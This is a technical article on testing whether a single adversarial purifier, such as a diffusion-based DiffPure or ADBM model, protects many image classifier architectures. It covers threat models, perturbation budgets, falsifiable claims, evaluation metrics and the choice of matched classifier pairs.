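# Testing whether one adversarial purifier protects many model architectures

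## Purifiers, protected models and the promise of one defence for all

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier by cleaning its input. A purifier, usually a neural network that can generate or restore images, transforms each incoming picture to remove any perturbation an attacker has added, and the classifier then labels the result. Because the classifier's own weights don't change, researchers have often presented a trained purifier as something that can be put in front of any classifier that handles the same kind of image. Whether one purifier does protect many different classifiers is an empirical question.

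### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to make a machine learning system produce wrong outputs. With images, the attacker usually starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values slightly until the label changes. People can still recognise what the altered picture shows, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in which the attacker computes how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, takes a small step that increases the error, pulls the image back if it is too far from the original, and repeats.

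The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, expressed as a norm (a way of measuring the change) and a size. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of the original levels. For example, the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other value in the image by up to 8 levels at the same time.

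The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. Both limit the total change, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few places. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested purifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with limits of 8/255 in the maximum norm, 1 in the Euclidean norm and 12 in the L1 norm. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values. An L1 limit of 12 allows an attacker to move twelve of them from one end of the scale to the other, or to shift all of them by about one level. A Euclidean limit of 1 allows one such extreme change, or a shift of between four and five levels everywhere. A purifier that repairs one of these kinds of damage may not repair another.

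A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the system's outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. But they allow the defender to keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as new random numbers drawn for every input. This exception matters for purifiers because most modern ones use randomness.

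Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. Measured robust accuracy can overstate a defence's robustness but not understate it, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed, and finding the worst possible perturbation exactly is usually infeasible.

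### Changing the classifier or changing its input

The standard alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a method with two nested steps. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss L(f(x + δ), y) of the classifier f on an image x with correct label y. The outer step adjusts the weights of f to reduce the loss on that perturbed image.

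NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The protection also tends to weaken against attacks unlike the one used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained against maximum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10. It kept 49.0% robust accuracy against that kind of attack, 19.2% against a Euclidean one and 4.8% against one that warps the image spatially. Adversarial training also protects only the model being trained, so an organisation with ten classifiers has to do it ten times.

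Purification does not change the classifier. The purifier g processes an image x and passes the result to the protected model, a classifier f, so the system's answer is f(g(x)). An attacker who knows both networks searches for the δ that maximises L(f(g(x + δ)), y). A tester should attack this defended pair as a single system. If an engineer replaces f with another classifier h and keeps g, the attacker faces a new function, h(g(x)), whose weak points may be different. The cross-model claim is that g, with its weights fixed, protects both f and h.

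A single purifier that protects many models would appeal to people who deploy them. In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) note that developers often reuse models that somebody else has trained. They cite a survey of 16,167 machine learning repositories on GitHub, in which 2,200 reused at least one of five popular image models. A developer who reuses a model may not have the original training data, and a vendor may not reveal the weights, which rules out adversarial training. Architectures also change, and each change would mean repeating the training. Li and colleagues make a similar case for foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks that are expensive to train even once. However, Nie and colleagues found their purifier too slow for real-time use.

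### How a diffusion purifier works

Early purifiers used several kinds of generative model, but diffusion models have since become the usual choice. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, describes Nie and colleagues' DiffPure as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

During training, a diffusion model receives clean images mixed with known amounts of Gaussian noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. DiffPure takes a trained diffusion model and starts it partway through this denoising process.

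First, the purifier adds a limited amount of noise to the incoming image x. The noisy version is √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises. At t* = 1, only noise would remain. Nie and colleagues mostly used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Next, the diffusion model removes noise step by step from t* back to zero, which should also remove the attacker's perturbation. The protected model then classifies the result.

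Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise accumulates, so noise can wash out a small perturbation, but it also washes out the image itself. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 against maximum-norm attacks, 0.1 against Euclidean attacks and 0.15 against spatial warping, so no single setting of the purifier was best against all three.

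They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. It equals the size of the attacker's perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. As Li and colleagues point out, such a bound can never fall below the size of the perturbation, so it does not show that the purifier removes anything, and the evidence for DiffPure comes from experiments.

The purifier adds random noise at the start and, in the original design, fresh noise at every denoising step, so two runs on the same image give slightly different outputs. This makes attacks harder, because a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose a little.

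Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. A purifier with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. One with random denoising kept a significant part of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise from both stages, and then lost most of it. They conclude that these purifiers mainly evade the attacker's best direction and may be rather weak at removing perturbations. An attacker would not normally have those numbers, so the measured robustness is real. But the result weakens the simple picture in which the purifier produces a clean image that any classifier can read.

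*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) explains that a diffusion model trained on clean images tends to move noisy images back towards clean ones. No classifier takes part in the training, so the purifier isn't fitted to one classifier's quirks. If its outputs look like ordinary photographs, any network that works on ordinary photographs should work on them too. This is the main argument for the claim that one purifier can protect many models.

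This argument has two gaps. First, the purifier's output is only approximately an ordinary photograph, and classifiers may differ in how they react to its flaws. Second, even if the purifier was trained independently of the classifier, its protection may still depend on the classifier, because an attacker can tailor the perturbation to each pair of purifier and classifier.

Many newer purifiers are also no longer independent of classifiers. Both Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues fine-tune the diffusion model on perturbations computed with a training classifier, meaning one whose outputs or gradients shape the purifier. Other designs use a classifier to steer the denoising, and *NADD* (2026) warns that these guiding classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

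### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The protected classifiers process images in different ways. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns and only later layers combine evidence from distant regions. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that this can bias such networks towards texture at the expense of shape. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and applies self-attention, which learns how much each patch should draw on every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) shows that some parts of the transformer attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found striking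 differences between the two families' internal representations, with the transformer's more uniform from layer to layer. A purifier leaves traces, such as slight smoothing, invented detail or a remnant of the attack, and a trace that is harmless to local filters could still mislead a network that pools information across the whole picture, or the reverse. The attacker's gradients also differ between architectures. Nie and colleagues note that adversarial training recipes developed for convolutional networks do not carry over directly to transformers, which is a reason for caution about purifiers too.

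### The promise since 2019

In 2019, Vaishnavi and colleagues explicitly defined a model-agnostic defence as one that leaves the protected models unmodified, moves between them unchanged while giving similar robustness, and needs no information about them beyond their output decisions. Attackers who took the purifier into account had broken earlier purifiers that seemed to meet this definition. Vaishnavi's team instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, directly against such attackers.

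One autoencoder, trained with three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, improved the robustness of all three. Under a PGD attack at 8/255 on the autoencoder and each classifier together, robust accuracy was between 42.9% and 45.3%, about equal to adversarial training for the strongest classifier and better for the other two. A more informative experiment, on MNIST's simple handwritten digits, used a classifier that had not been part of the autoencoder's training. An autoencoder trained only to make its training classifiers answer correctly left this unseen classifier with 11.85% robust accuracy and only 28.75% accuracy on clean digits. The autoencoder's outputs were unrecognisable to people, and it had in effect learned an encoding that worked for its training classifiers but not for others. Adding a penalty for outputs that differed from the original image raised robust accuracy on the unseen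 classifier to 85.33%. On CIFAR-10, the protection did not transfer to unseen classifiers even with this penalty.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, used a similar combination. They updated only the purifier, trained it on attacks against the purifier and classifier together, and added a pixel-by-pixel penalty to help it transfer. They then moved it to three other classifiers without retraining. All three were ResNet-18 networks that differed in their adversarial training, so the test doesn't show whether the purifier transfers to a different architecture. Adding the purifier slightly lowered the classifiers' accuracy against PGD, from 43.3%, 43.6% and 48.5% to 41.7%, 41.7% and 46.8%. Older purifiers had lowered it much further, to between 8% and 34%.

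Nie and colleagues made a much broader claim for DiffPure in 2022, because its purifier could be trained without a classifier. They described it as agnostic to both the attack and the architecture, and reported gains over adversarial training on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, although stronger attacks have since reduced its measured robustness considerably. Li and colleagues later fine-tuned a purifier with one convolutional classifier, then used it with a smaller convolutional classifier and a vision transformer. They reported robust accuracy comparable to that of purifiers trained for each, and guessed that this was because adversarial noise itself tends to transfer between models.

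Recent papers still make this claim. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a purifier fine-tuned with one WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, and then tested in front of a larger WideResNet and a ResNet-50. The paper concludes that its models "can be seamlessly adapted to new classifiers", though all three networks are convolutional. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from classifiers to agents that read web pages and photographs and act on them. In that work, shrinking each image to the diffusion model's fixed resolution, a long-standing practice in purifier design, raised the loss of accuracy on clean, text-heavy photographs from 4.0 to 35.7 percentage points because resizing made small lettering unreadable.

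## Stating the claim so that a test can fail it

Some researchers who write that a purifier "generalises across models" mean that it worked in front of the two or three classifiers they tried, while others mean that it would work in front of any classifier. An experiment can contradict such a claim only if the claim specifies which models, attacks and purifier settings it covers, and how much protection the purifier should give.

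Carlini and colleagues argue that it must be possible for an experiment to contradict a scientific claim, and that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the claim includes no perturbation budget, an attacker can refute it by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If it leaves open what the attacker knows, its supporters can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Testers, in turn, must stay inside the threat model that the defender has stated. If a defender claims robustness to Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with a maximum-norm change of 0.1 has learned something useful but has not broken the defence. A claim that one purifier protects many models must be equally precise about which models it covers.

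### Four versions of the claim

Let R(g, f, a) be the robust accuracy of purifier g in front of protected model f under attack a. The threat model permits a set of attacks A, all limited to a stated budget such as 8/255 in the maximum norm. The claim also needs a promised level r, for example 40%. The cross-model claim then has at least four versions, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it promises | What would refute it |
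|---|---|---|
| Listed models | R(g, f, a) ≥ r for every f on a given list and every a in A | A permitted attack that pushes one listed model below r |
| Same family | The same for every f in a defined family, including models that played no part in developing g | A permitted attack that pushes any model in that family below r |
| New families | The same for every f in that family and in other named families that played no part in developing g | A permitted attack that pushes any model in any of those families below r |
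| Any classifier | The same for every f that handles this kind of image | A permitted attack that pushes any classifier, of whatever design, below r |

All four promises cover every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet, so a test can refute a promise but can't prove it.

The family has to be defined before the test, for example as "WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with at least 94% clean accuracy." Otherwise, the purifier's developers can decide afterwards that a model with a bad result was not a proper member. "Every model in the family" is also a strict standard, since one oddly trained network is enough to refute it. A developer could instead promise protection for nine in ten models from a defined population, and the tester would then need a sample of models instead of a single counterexample.

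Taken literally, the claim that a purifier protects any classifier is false if the purifier leaves detectable traces. An engineer could build a classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly but gives a wrong answer whenever it detects those traces. A defensible claim has to limit which classifiers it covers, and it needs a proof, because testing models can't establish it, however many are tested.

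Published claims are often broader than the experiments behind them. The conclusion in *AMRM-Pure* about "new classifiers" rests on two networks. With a purifier tuned on a WRN-28-10 (a WideResNet with 28 layers, ten times the usual width), robust accuracy was 58.37% for a larger WRN-70-16 and 54.22% for a ResNet-50, both under perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. These results support a claim about the models tested. They include one model from the same family as the WRN-28-10 and one with a closely related convolutional design, but provide no evidence about transformers.

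Some statements that sound like cross-model claims don't say whether one purifier protects many architectures. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that its purifier "consistently achieves the best performance across different classifier architectures". A better purifier would refute this ranking, but the ranking could hold even if every purifier in the comparison protected some architecture badly. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, define a "generalised purifier" for one given classifier. It must preserve that classifier's predictions on clean images, attacked images, and images unlike the training data, so it generalises across images rather than classifiers. The definition also compares the classifier's prediction with its own earlier prediction instead of the correct label, so a purifier could satisfy it while preserving mistakes.

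Experiments by Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* give an example of a refutation. They placed a pre-trained transformer in front of a classifier as a purifier and tuned only its normalisation layers, using as many randomly chosen attacked images as there were classes. They tuned two versions with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, then tested them on CIFAR-10 without further tuning. In front of another vision transformer, the two versions gave 51.17% and 47.66% robust accuracy. In front of a WideResNet, both gave 7.42%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Versions tuned directly for the WideResNet had reached 44.34% and 30.27%. Both transfers involved the same change of images, so that change can't explain the difference by itself. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity to the protected model's structure. The attacks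 targeted the classifier alone and ignored the purifier, so the new-families claim failed for this purifier even against a weak attacker.

### Settings that must stay fixed

A diffusion purifier's behavior depends on its weights, its noise level, its number of denoising steps and its sampler, which is the rule for turning the network's noise predictions into successively cleaner images. Li and colleagues kept DiffPure's weights fixed and varied the other three on CIFAR-10. The DDPM sampler in their tests adds fresh randomness during denoising, unlike the DDIM sampler. They measured the noise level in forward steps, out of about 1,000 for a complete diffusion process. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm.

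| Sampler | Noise level | Denoising steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 100 | 100 | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| DDPM | 100 | 5 | 68.75% | 31.25% |
| DDIM | 100 | 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| DDIM | 100 | 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| DDIM | 150 | 5 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Robust accuracy ranges from 31.25% to 49.02% with one set of weights. Many papers report improvements much smaller than this 17.77-point range. Robust accuracy can also change irregularly with the number of steps. *AMRM-Pure* reports that one tuned purifier had a robust accuracy of 49.22% with 15 time steps, 51.34% with 20, 62.13% with 25 and 58.22% with 30.

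A tester who picks the best setting for each protected model is testing several defences that happen to share weights. The cross-model claim is that one setting works for every model. Tuning for each model supports only the weaker claim that every model has some setting that works. The weaker claim may still be useful, since changing a noise level takes far less work than retraining a network. But whoever deploys the purifier then needs labelled images, access to each classifier's answers, and an attack to tune against, and the claim should state these requirements.

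Nie and colleagues followed the stricter practice in their ImageNet comparison, using one noise level for two convolutional networks and a transformer. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they used 0.075, 0.1 or 0.125, depending on the attacks. Results from different experiments in the paper may therefore come from slightly different purifiers, and a tester shouldn't combine them as evidence about a single purifier.

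Input resolution needs the same care. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, but many pre-trained vision transformers expect 224 by 224. The tester therefore has to enlarge the images, and the purifier's task depends on whether this happens before or after purification. The simplest rule is that the purifier receives and returns images of one fixed size, and any further resizing counts as part of the protected model. Resizing inside the purifier can itself be harmful, as Lin and colleagues found with text-heavy photographs.

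Most classifiers first normalise an image by shifting and rescaling its colour values, using constants that vary from model to model. A purifier should therefore take and return values between 0 and 1, after which each protected model applies its own normalisation. If a tester feeds the purifier images already normalised for a particular classifier, the purifier's input changes with every model, and a budget of 8/255 applied to those rescaled values no longer means a change of eight colour levels.

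### Which classifiers shaped the purifier

Purifiers also differ in how many classifiers are used to train them. Nie and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on images alone, with no classifier. Li and colleagues used one classifier, a WRN-70-16 with frozen weights. At each step of fine-tuning, they searched for a perturbation that made this classifier mislabel the purifier's reconstruction, then trained the purifier to undo that perturbation. Vaishnavi's team trained its autoencoder with three classifiers at once.

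A model tests generalisation only if it lies outside this exposure. A good result on the training classifier shows that the training worked, which is necessary but is weak evidence that the purifier protects other models. The exposure can account for much of a purifier's benefit. In front of the WRN-70-16, Li and colleagues measured 42.2% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 47.7% for their own purifier, ADBM. When they generated the training perturbations without the classifier, ADBM reached only 44.0%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore depended on using the classifier in training, and it is unclear how much of that part would carry over to other models.

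A protected model can differ from the training classifier to varying degrees. It may have the same architecture but different weights, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where every classifier was a ResNet-18. It may be a larger or smaller member of the same family, or it may belong to a different family. Only tests on a different family can support a claim that the purifier protects new families.

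Researchers disagree about which kind of exposure is better. *DBLP* (2025) warns that reliance on auxiliary classifiers often compromises generalisation. Chen and Lu see a risk in training a purifier only on images, because it then has no information about what classifiers need and its training differs from theirs. Developers usually train classifiers on recoloured, rotated and blended pictures, but avoid such alterations for diffusion models because they want natural-looking output. The purifier may then pull an unusual picture towards its own training images and away from anything the classifier recognises. The attackers in Chen and Lu's experiments didn't take the purifier into account, so the experiments are better evidence about damage to harmless images than about robustness. Neither argument is enough to predict how a particular purifier will behave, but both are reasons to report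 exposure next to every result.

A classifier can also be exposed through the purifier's settings. Chen and Lu note that researchers typically tune a purifier's hyperparameters (settings chosen by people instead of learned in training) on validation accuracy, which requires a classifier. For example, Nie and colleagues measured how the noise level affected accuracy when the purifier was paired with a WRN-28-10 classifier. If a developer chooses a noise level because it suits a certain classifier, that classifier has shaped the purifier even though its gradients weren't used in training. A tester should treat that classifier as exposed and look for evidence from other classifiers.

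### What to measure

The basic measure is R(g, f), the robust accuracy of model f when defended by purifier g, under the strongest permitted attack the tester could find. R(f) is the robust accuracy of f with no purifier under the same budget. Each protected model needs its own R(g, f), because an average can hide a model that the purifier fails to protect.

The gain over no defence is R(g, f) − R(f). For a classifier with ordinary training, R(f) is usually close to zero, so the gain nearly equals the robust accuracy R(g, f). The subtraction matters when the classifier is already somewhat robust, as with the adversarially trained networks that did slightly worse with Zhou and colleagues' purifier than without it.

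The gain over an untuned purifier is R(g, f) − R(g₀, f), where g₀ is the same purifier before fine-tuning, with the same settings. This difference isolates the effect of the shared tuning, which a comparison with some other purifier can't do. In *AMRM-Pure*, the shared purifier in front of the WRN-70-16 beat DiffPure by 16.2 points. The untuned version reached 52.07% with that architecture in another of the paper's experiments. If the attacks in the two experiments were the same, the shared tuning added only 6.3 points, and the rest came from a different underlying model and purification method.

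The retraining gap is R(g_f, f) − R(g, f), where g_f is a purifier trained by the same recipe with f as its training classifier. It measures what the user loses by sharing one purifier. A small gap is good only if R(g_f, f) is high, since a recipe that works badly for some model will also produce a small gap. *AMRM-Pure* reports 63.94% for a tuned purifier with a WRN-70-16, in the same experiment as the 52.07% figure, but the accompanying text doesn't identify the training classifier. If it was the WRN-70-16, the retraining gap is 5.6 points, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the transfer as seamless.

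The architecture gap is R(g, f) − R(g, h), the difference in R between two models protected by the same purifier. If the gap is large, a result on f is a poor predictor of the result on h, even if the purifier helps both.

All four measures are differences between robust accuracies. Each accuracy may be overstated, and the errors don't necessarily cancel. If the attack works well on a convolutional network and badly on a transformer, the architecture gap will be wrong, and the tester won't know by how much.

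Each of these figures should be reported with clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues count omitting it as a severe flaw in an evaluation, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may not be worth having. The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the protected model. *MANI-Pure* tests CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images and can label pictures without training specifically for the task, on CIFAR-10. One version of CLIP had 78.32% clean accuracy without a purifier, 67.58% with DiffPure and 71.88% with the paper's own purifier.

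With these definitions, a claim that a test could refute might be that this purifier, tuned only with a WRN-70-16, gives at least 40% robust accuracy in front of any CIFAR-10 vision transformer that has at least 90% clean accuracy, and lowers clean accuracy by at most five points. The purifier's weights, noise level, sampler, number of steps and input resolution stay fixed. The attacker can be anyone with full knowledge of both the purifier and the classifier who changes no colour value by more than 8/255.

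### One purifier in front of two new classifiers

Li and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with enough results to calculate most of these measures. They took the ADBM purifier that they had fine-tuned with a WRN-70-16 and placed it, unchanged, in front of a WRN-28-10 and a vision transformer. For comparison, they trained a separate ADBM purifier with each of these two classifiers and tested DiffPure, the untuned starting point. The robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 under a full white-box attack at 8/255 in the maximum norm. The gains and gaps are differences between these accuracies.

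| | WRN-28-10 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (untuned) | 42.4% | 25.0% |
| Shared ADBM | 45.1% | 28.9% |
| ADBM trained for this model | 45.3% | 30.9% |
| Gain over the untuned purifier | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Retraining gap | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that the shared purifier is comparable to purifiers trained for each model, and the small retraining gaps support this. But the architecture gap with the shared purifier is 16.2 points. A user who read only the WRN-28-10 result would expect about 45% robust accuracy but get about 29% with the transformer.

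Most of that difference does not come from sharing a purifier. The gap between architectures is 17.4 points with DiffPure, which was trained without a classifier, and still 14.4 points when each model has its own ADBM purifier. Purification protected this transformer less whichever classifier the purifier was trained with, so retraining it for that model would recover only a small part of the loss.

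On the WRN-28-10, the shared purifier kept 2.7 of the 2.9 points that dedicated tuning added to DiffPure, but on the transformer it kept 3.9 of 5.9, or about two thirds. This would fit a purifier partly specialised to convolutional networks, although differences this small, measured on 512 images, could easily be sampling error.

The experiment supports a listed-models claim that promises only that the shared purifier improves on DiffPure for these two classifiers under this attack. It tests the same-family claim on one unseen WideResNet, smaller than the training classifier, and the new-families claim on one transformer. It can't establish anything about classifiers in general. Neither result contradicts a promise to come within three points of a purifier trained for the model, but the 28.9% figure does refute the sample claim above, which promises 40% for any such transformer. "Comparable"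 could mean either promise, so a developer should commit to a number before running the test.

It also leaves the cause of the transformer's lower figure open, because Li and colleagues did not report either model's clean accuracy behind the purifier. Without a purifier, the transformer had 90.6% clean accuracy, against 97.0% for the WRN-70-16 used as the training classifier. Purification alone may have reduced the transformer's accuracy much more than the WRN's, even without an attack. Or the transformer may have classified purified images well but been easier to attack through the purifier. The right fix depends on the cause, because clearer purifier output might solve the first problem but not the second. The gap also may not be typical of transformers. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues measured 43.18% robust accuracy for a transformer, between the 40.93% and 44.39% of two convolutional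 networks, although their attack was weaker than the one Li and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues also tested the same pairs with L1 and Euclidean budgets, but the numbers look inconsistent with their main results. With DiffPure in front, the WRN-70-16 had 44.3% robust accuracy in the L1 norm and 60.8% in the Euclidean norm. The WRN-28-10 had 60.3% and 43.8%, almost exactly the reverse, whereas the transformer's results follow the same order as the WRN-70-16's. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two columns for one classifier. As printed, the transformer does 2.1 points better than the WRN-28-10 behind the shared purifier in the Euclidean norm. With the swap undone, it does 7.6 points worse. The average over the two norms is the same in either order, and the transformer's is about 6.5 points lower. Until someone confirms the correct order, the maximum-norm figures are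 the ones to rely on.

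## Choosing the models to protect

A purifier that protects three similar networks may still fail to protect a fourth with a different design or different training. The choice of models therefore limits what a test can show. It also affects whether the tester can explain a bad result. If robust accuracy falls by ten points from one model to the next, the architecture may be the cause, but the two models usually differ in several other ways.

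### What each family adds

| Family | Examples | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Residual convolutional networks | ResNet-50, WideResNet | A link to most published results |
| Modern convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | Convolution combined with transformer-style training |
| Mobile convolutional networks | MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 | Small networks with depthwise-separable filters |
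| Plain vision transformers | ViT, DeiT | Attention across the whole image from the first layer |
| Windowed transformers | Swin | Attention inside small windows |
| Hybrids | MobileViT | Convolution and attention in one network |
| Image encoders | CLIP | Very broad training data, with classes described in words |

In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so information can also bypass the block. Most purifier developers tune and test on these networks, so a good result on another one is weak evidence that the purifier protects other architectures. The tester still needs at least one residual network to check that the attack's results are consistent with published results.

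ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with many features taken from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches and long training with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). If a purifier protects ConvNeXt but not a transformer with similar training, attention becomes a more likely cause of the failure than the training.

Mobile networks save computation with depthwise-separable convolutions. An ordinary filter combines all of a layer's input channels (the feature maps it receives), while a depthwise-separable convolution filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels at each point. MobileNetV2, a network of this kind, has 3.4 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, point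 out that depthwise-separable designs dominate small devices, but the foundational tests of simple image-cleaning defences used other kinds of convolutional network.

Unlike a plain vision transformer, Swin applies attention only inside small windows, whose borders shift from layer to layer, so its early layers work almost as locally as those of a convolutional network. If a purifier protects both transformers and convolutional networks, hybrids are the easiest family to leave out when computing time is short. The exception is when the claim covers small devices, because developers designed MobileViT, a hybrid, for them.

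CLIP converts an image and each class's written description into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's. Its training data was much broader than ImageNet, so it may react differently to purified images than models trained on ImageNet do. CLIP's image encoder comes in convolutional and transformer versions, so the name alone doesn't identify an architecture, and a tester has to specify which version was used with the purifier.

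Which of these families to test depends on the claim. Testing a claim about WideResNets requires several WideResNets but no transformers, while testing a claim about new families requires models from every family the claim names.

### Differences that look like architecture effects

When Li and colleagues tested one ADBM purifier in front of a WideResNet and a vision transformer, robust accuracy was about 16 points lower with the transformer. Architecture is only one possible cause of a gap like this. Classifiers with different architectures often also differ in training recipe, training data, input resolution, size and clean accuracy, and any of these could affect how well they classify purified images.

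Training recipes differ because engineers adapt them to each architecture. Transformers usually need heavier augmentation than older convolutional networks. A classifier trained on many blurred or recoloured pictures may tolerate the purifier's smoothing better, whatever its architecture. Chen and Lu blame a mismatch in augmentation between purifier and classifier for some of the accuracy that diffusion purifiers lose on unusual images. Pretraining can have a similar effect. Many transformers are pretrained on a much larger image collection before their final training on ImageNet, so their training data is far more varied than that of a ResNet trained on ImageNet alone.

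Resolution affects the attacker's task as well as the purifier's. The convolutional network Inception-v3 usually takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 268,203 colour values, compared with 150,528 at 224 by 224. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to that amount, so the attacker has more freedom on the larger image.

Larger networks often have higher robust accuracy, but this can result from their higher clean accuracy. With the untuned purifier in *AMRM-Pure*, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.57% for the WRN-28-10 and 52.07% for the much larger WRN-70-16. Clean accuracy behind the purifier also rose, from 92.03% to 94.91%, and robust accuracy was 55% of clean accuracy for both networks. *AMRM-Pure* takes such results as a sign that extra capacity helps robustness, but the larger network's higher clean accuracy could explain the whole difference.

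Differences in clean accuracy can produce much larger gaps in robust accuracy. *MANI-Pure* tested its purifier on CIFAR-10 with two CLIP encoders, a large transformer (ViT-L/14) and a convolutional ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 92.19% with the transformer and 62.70% with the ResNet. This 29.5-point gap is weak evidence of an architecture effect, because the two encoders already differed by 28.9 points on clean images behind the same purifier (94.14% and 65.23%). Under attack, the transformer kept 98% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet kept 96%.

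The attacks in that experiment were probably weak. The paper's PGD attacks ran for only ten steps, and it reports 85.55% robust accuracy for DiffPure with the CLIP transformer. In *AMRM-Pure*, DiffPure with a WideResNet had 42.20% robust accuracy under a 200-step attack. The classifiers differ, but the gap is large enough to be a warning. A weak attack leaves every model close to its clean accuracy, so a robustness comparison ends up measuring clean accuracy and can hide real differences in robustness.

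A tester should therefore report each model's clean accuracy with and without the purifier, alongside its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy without the purifier describes the classifier, while clean accuracy with it is roughly the ceiling for robust accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by this ceiling gives the share of correct answers that survives the attack. This ratio doesn't completely remove the confound, because the images a weaker classifier gets right may be the easier ones, but the clean accuracies show whether a gap between models existed before the attack.

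### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two models that differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible. The tester needs two architectures with the same training data, recipe, resolution and approximate size to isolate the effect of architecture, and two models of the same architecture trained with different recipes to isolate the effect of the recipe.

Some suitable pairs are publicly available. The smallest standard versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a windowed transformer, have nearly the same number of parameters and clean accuracies within about a point of each other. Both were trained on the same ImageNet images with similar recipes. For a pair that differs only in training recipe, the PyTorch library provides two sets of ResNet-50 weights, one from an older recipe with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet and one from a newer recipe with about 81%. On CIFAR-10,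 where training takes little compute, a tester can train both members of a pair.

A training recipe that suits a ResNet may leave a transformer poorly trained, so using the same recipe for both can mean comparing a good classifier with a bad one. If the tester can't match both recipe and clean accuracy, testing two pairs of models is better than testing one. The models in the first pair share a recipe. In the second pair, each model uses the best recipe for its architecture, and the two are matched on clean accuracy. If the gap between architectures is about the same in both pairs, neither the difference in recipe nor the difference in clean accuracy is likely to explain it.

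The most informative design trains each of two architectures with each of two recipes. Suppose that, behind one purifier, a ResNet has 48% robust accuracy with an old recipe and 44% with a new one, while a transformer has 40% and 36%. A tester who had only the ResNet with the old recipe and the transformer with the new one would find a gap of 12 points. With all four models, the tester could attribute 8 of those points to architecture and 4 to training. If the transformer instead had 44% with the new recipe, the gap between architectures would be 8 points under the old recipe and zero under the new one. Any claim about the effect of architecture would then have to specify the recipe.

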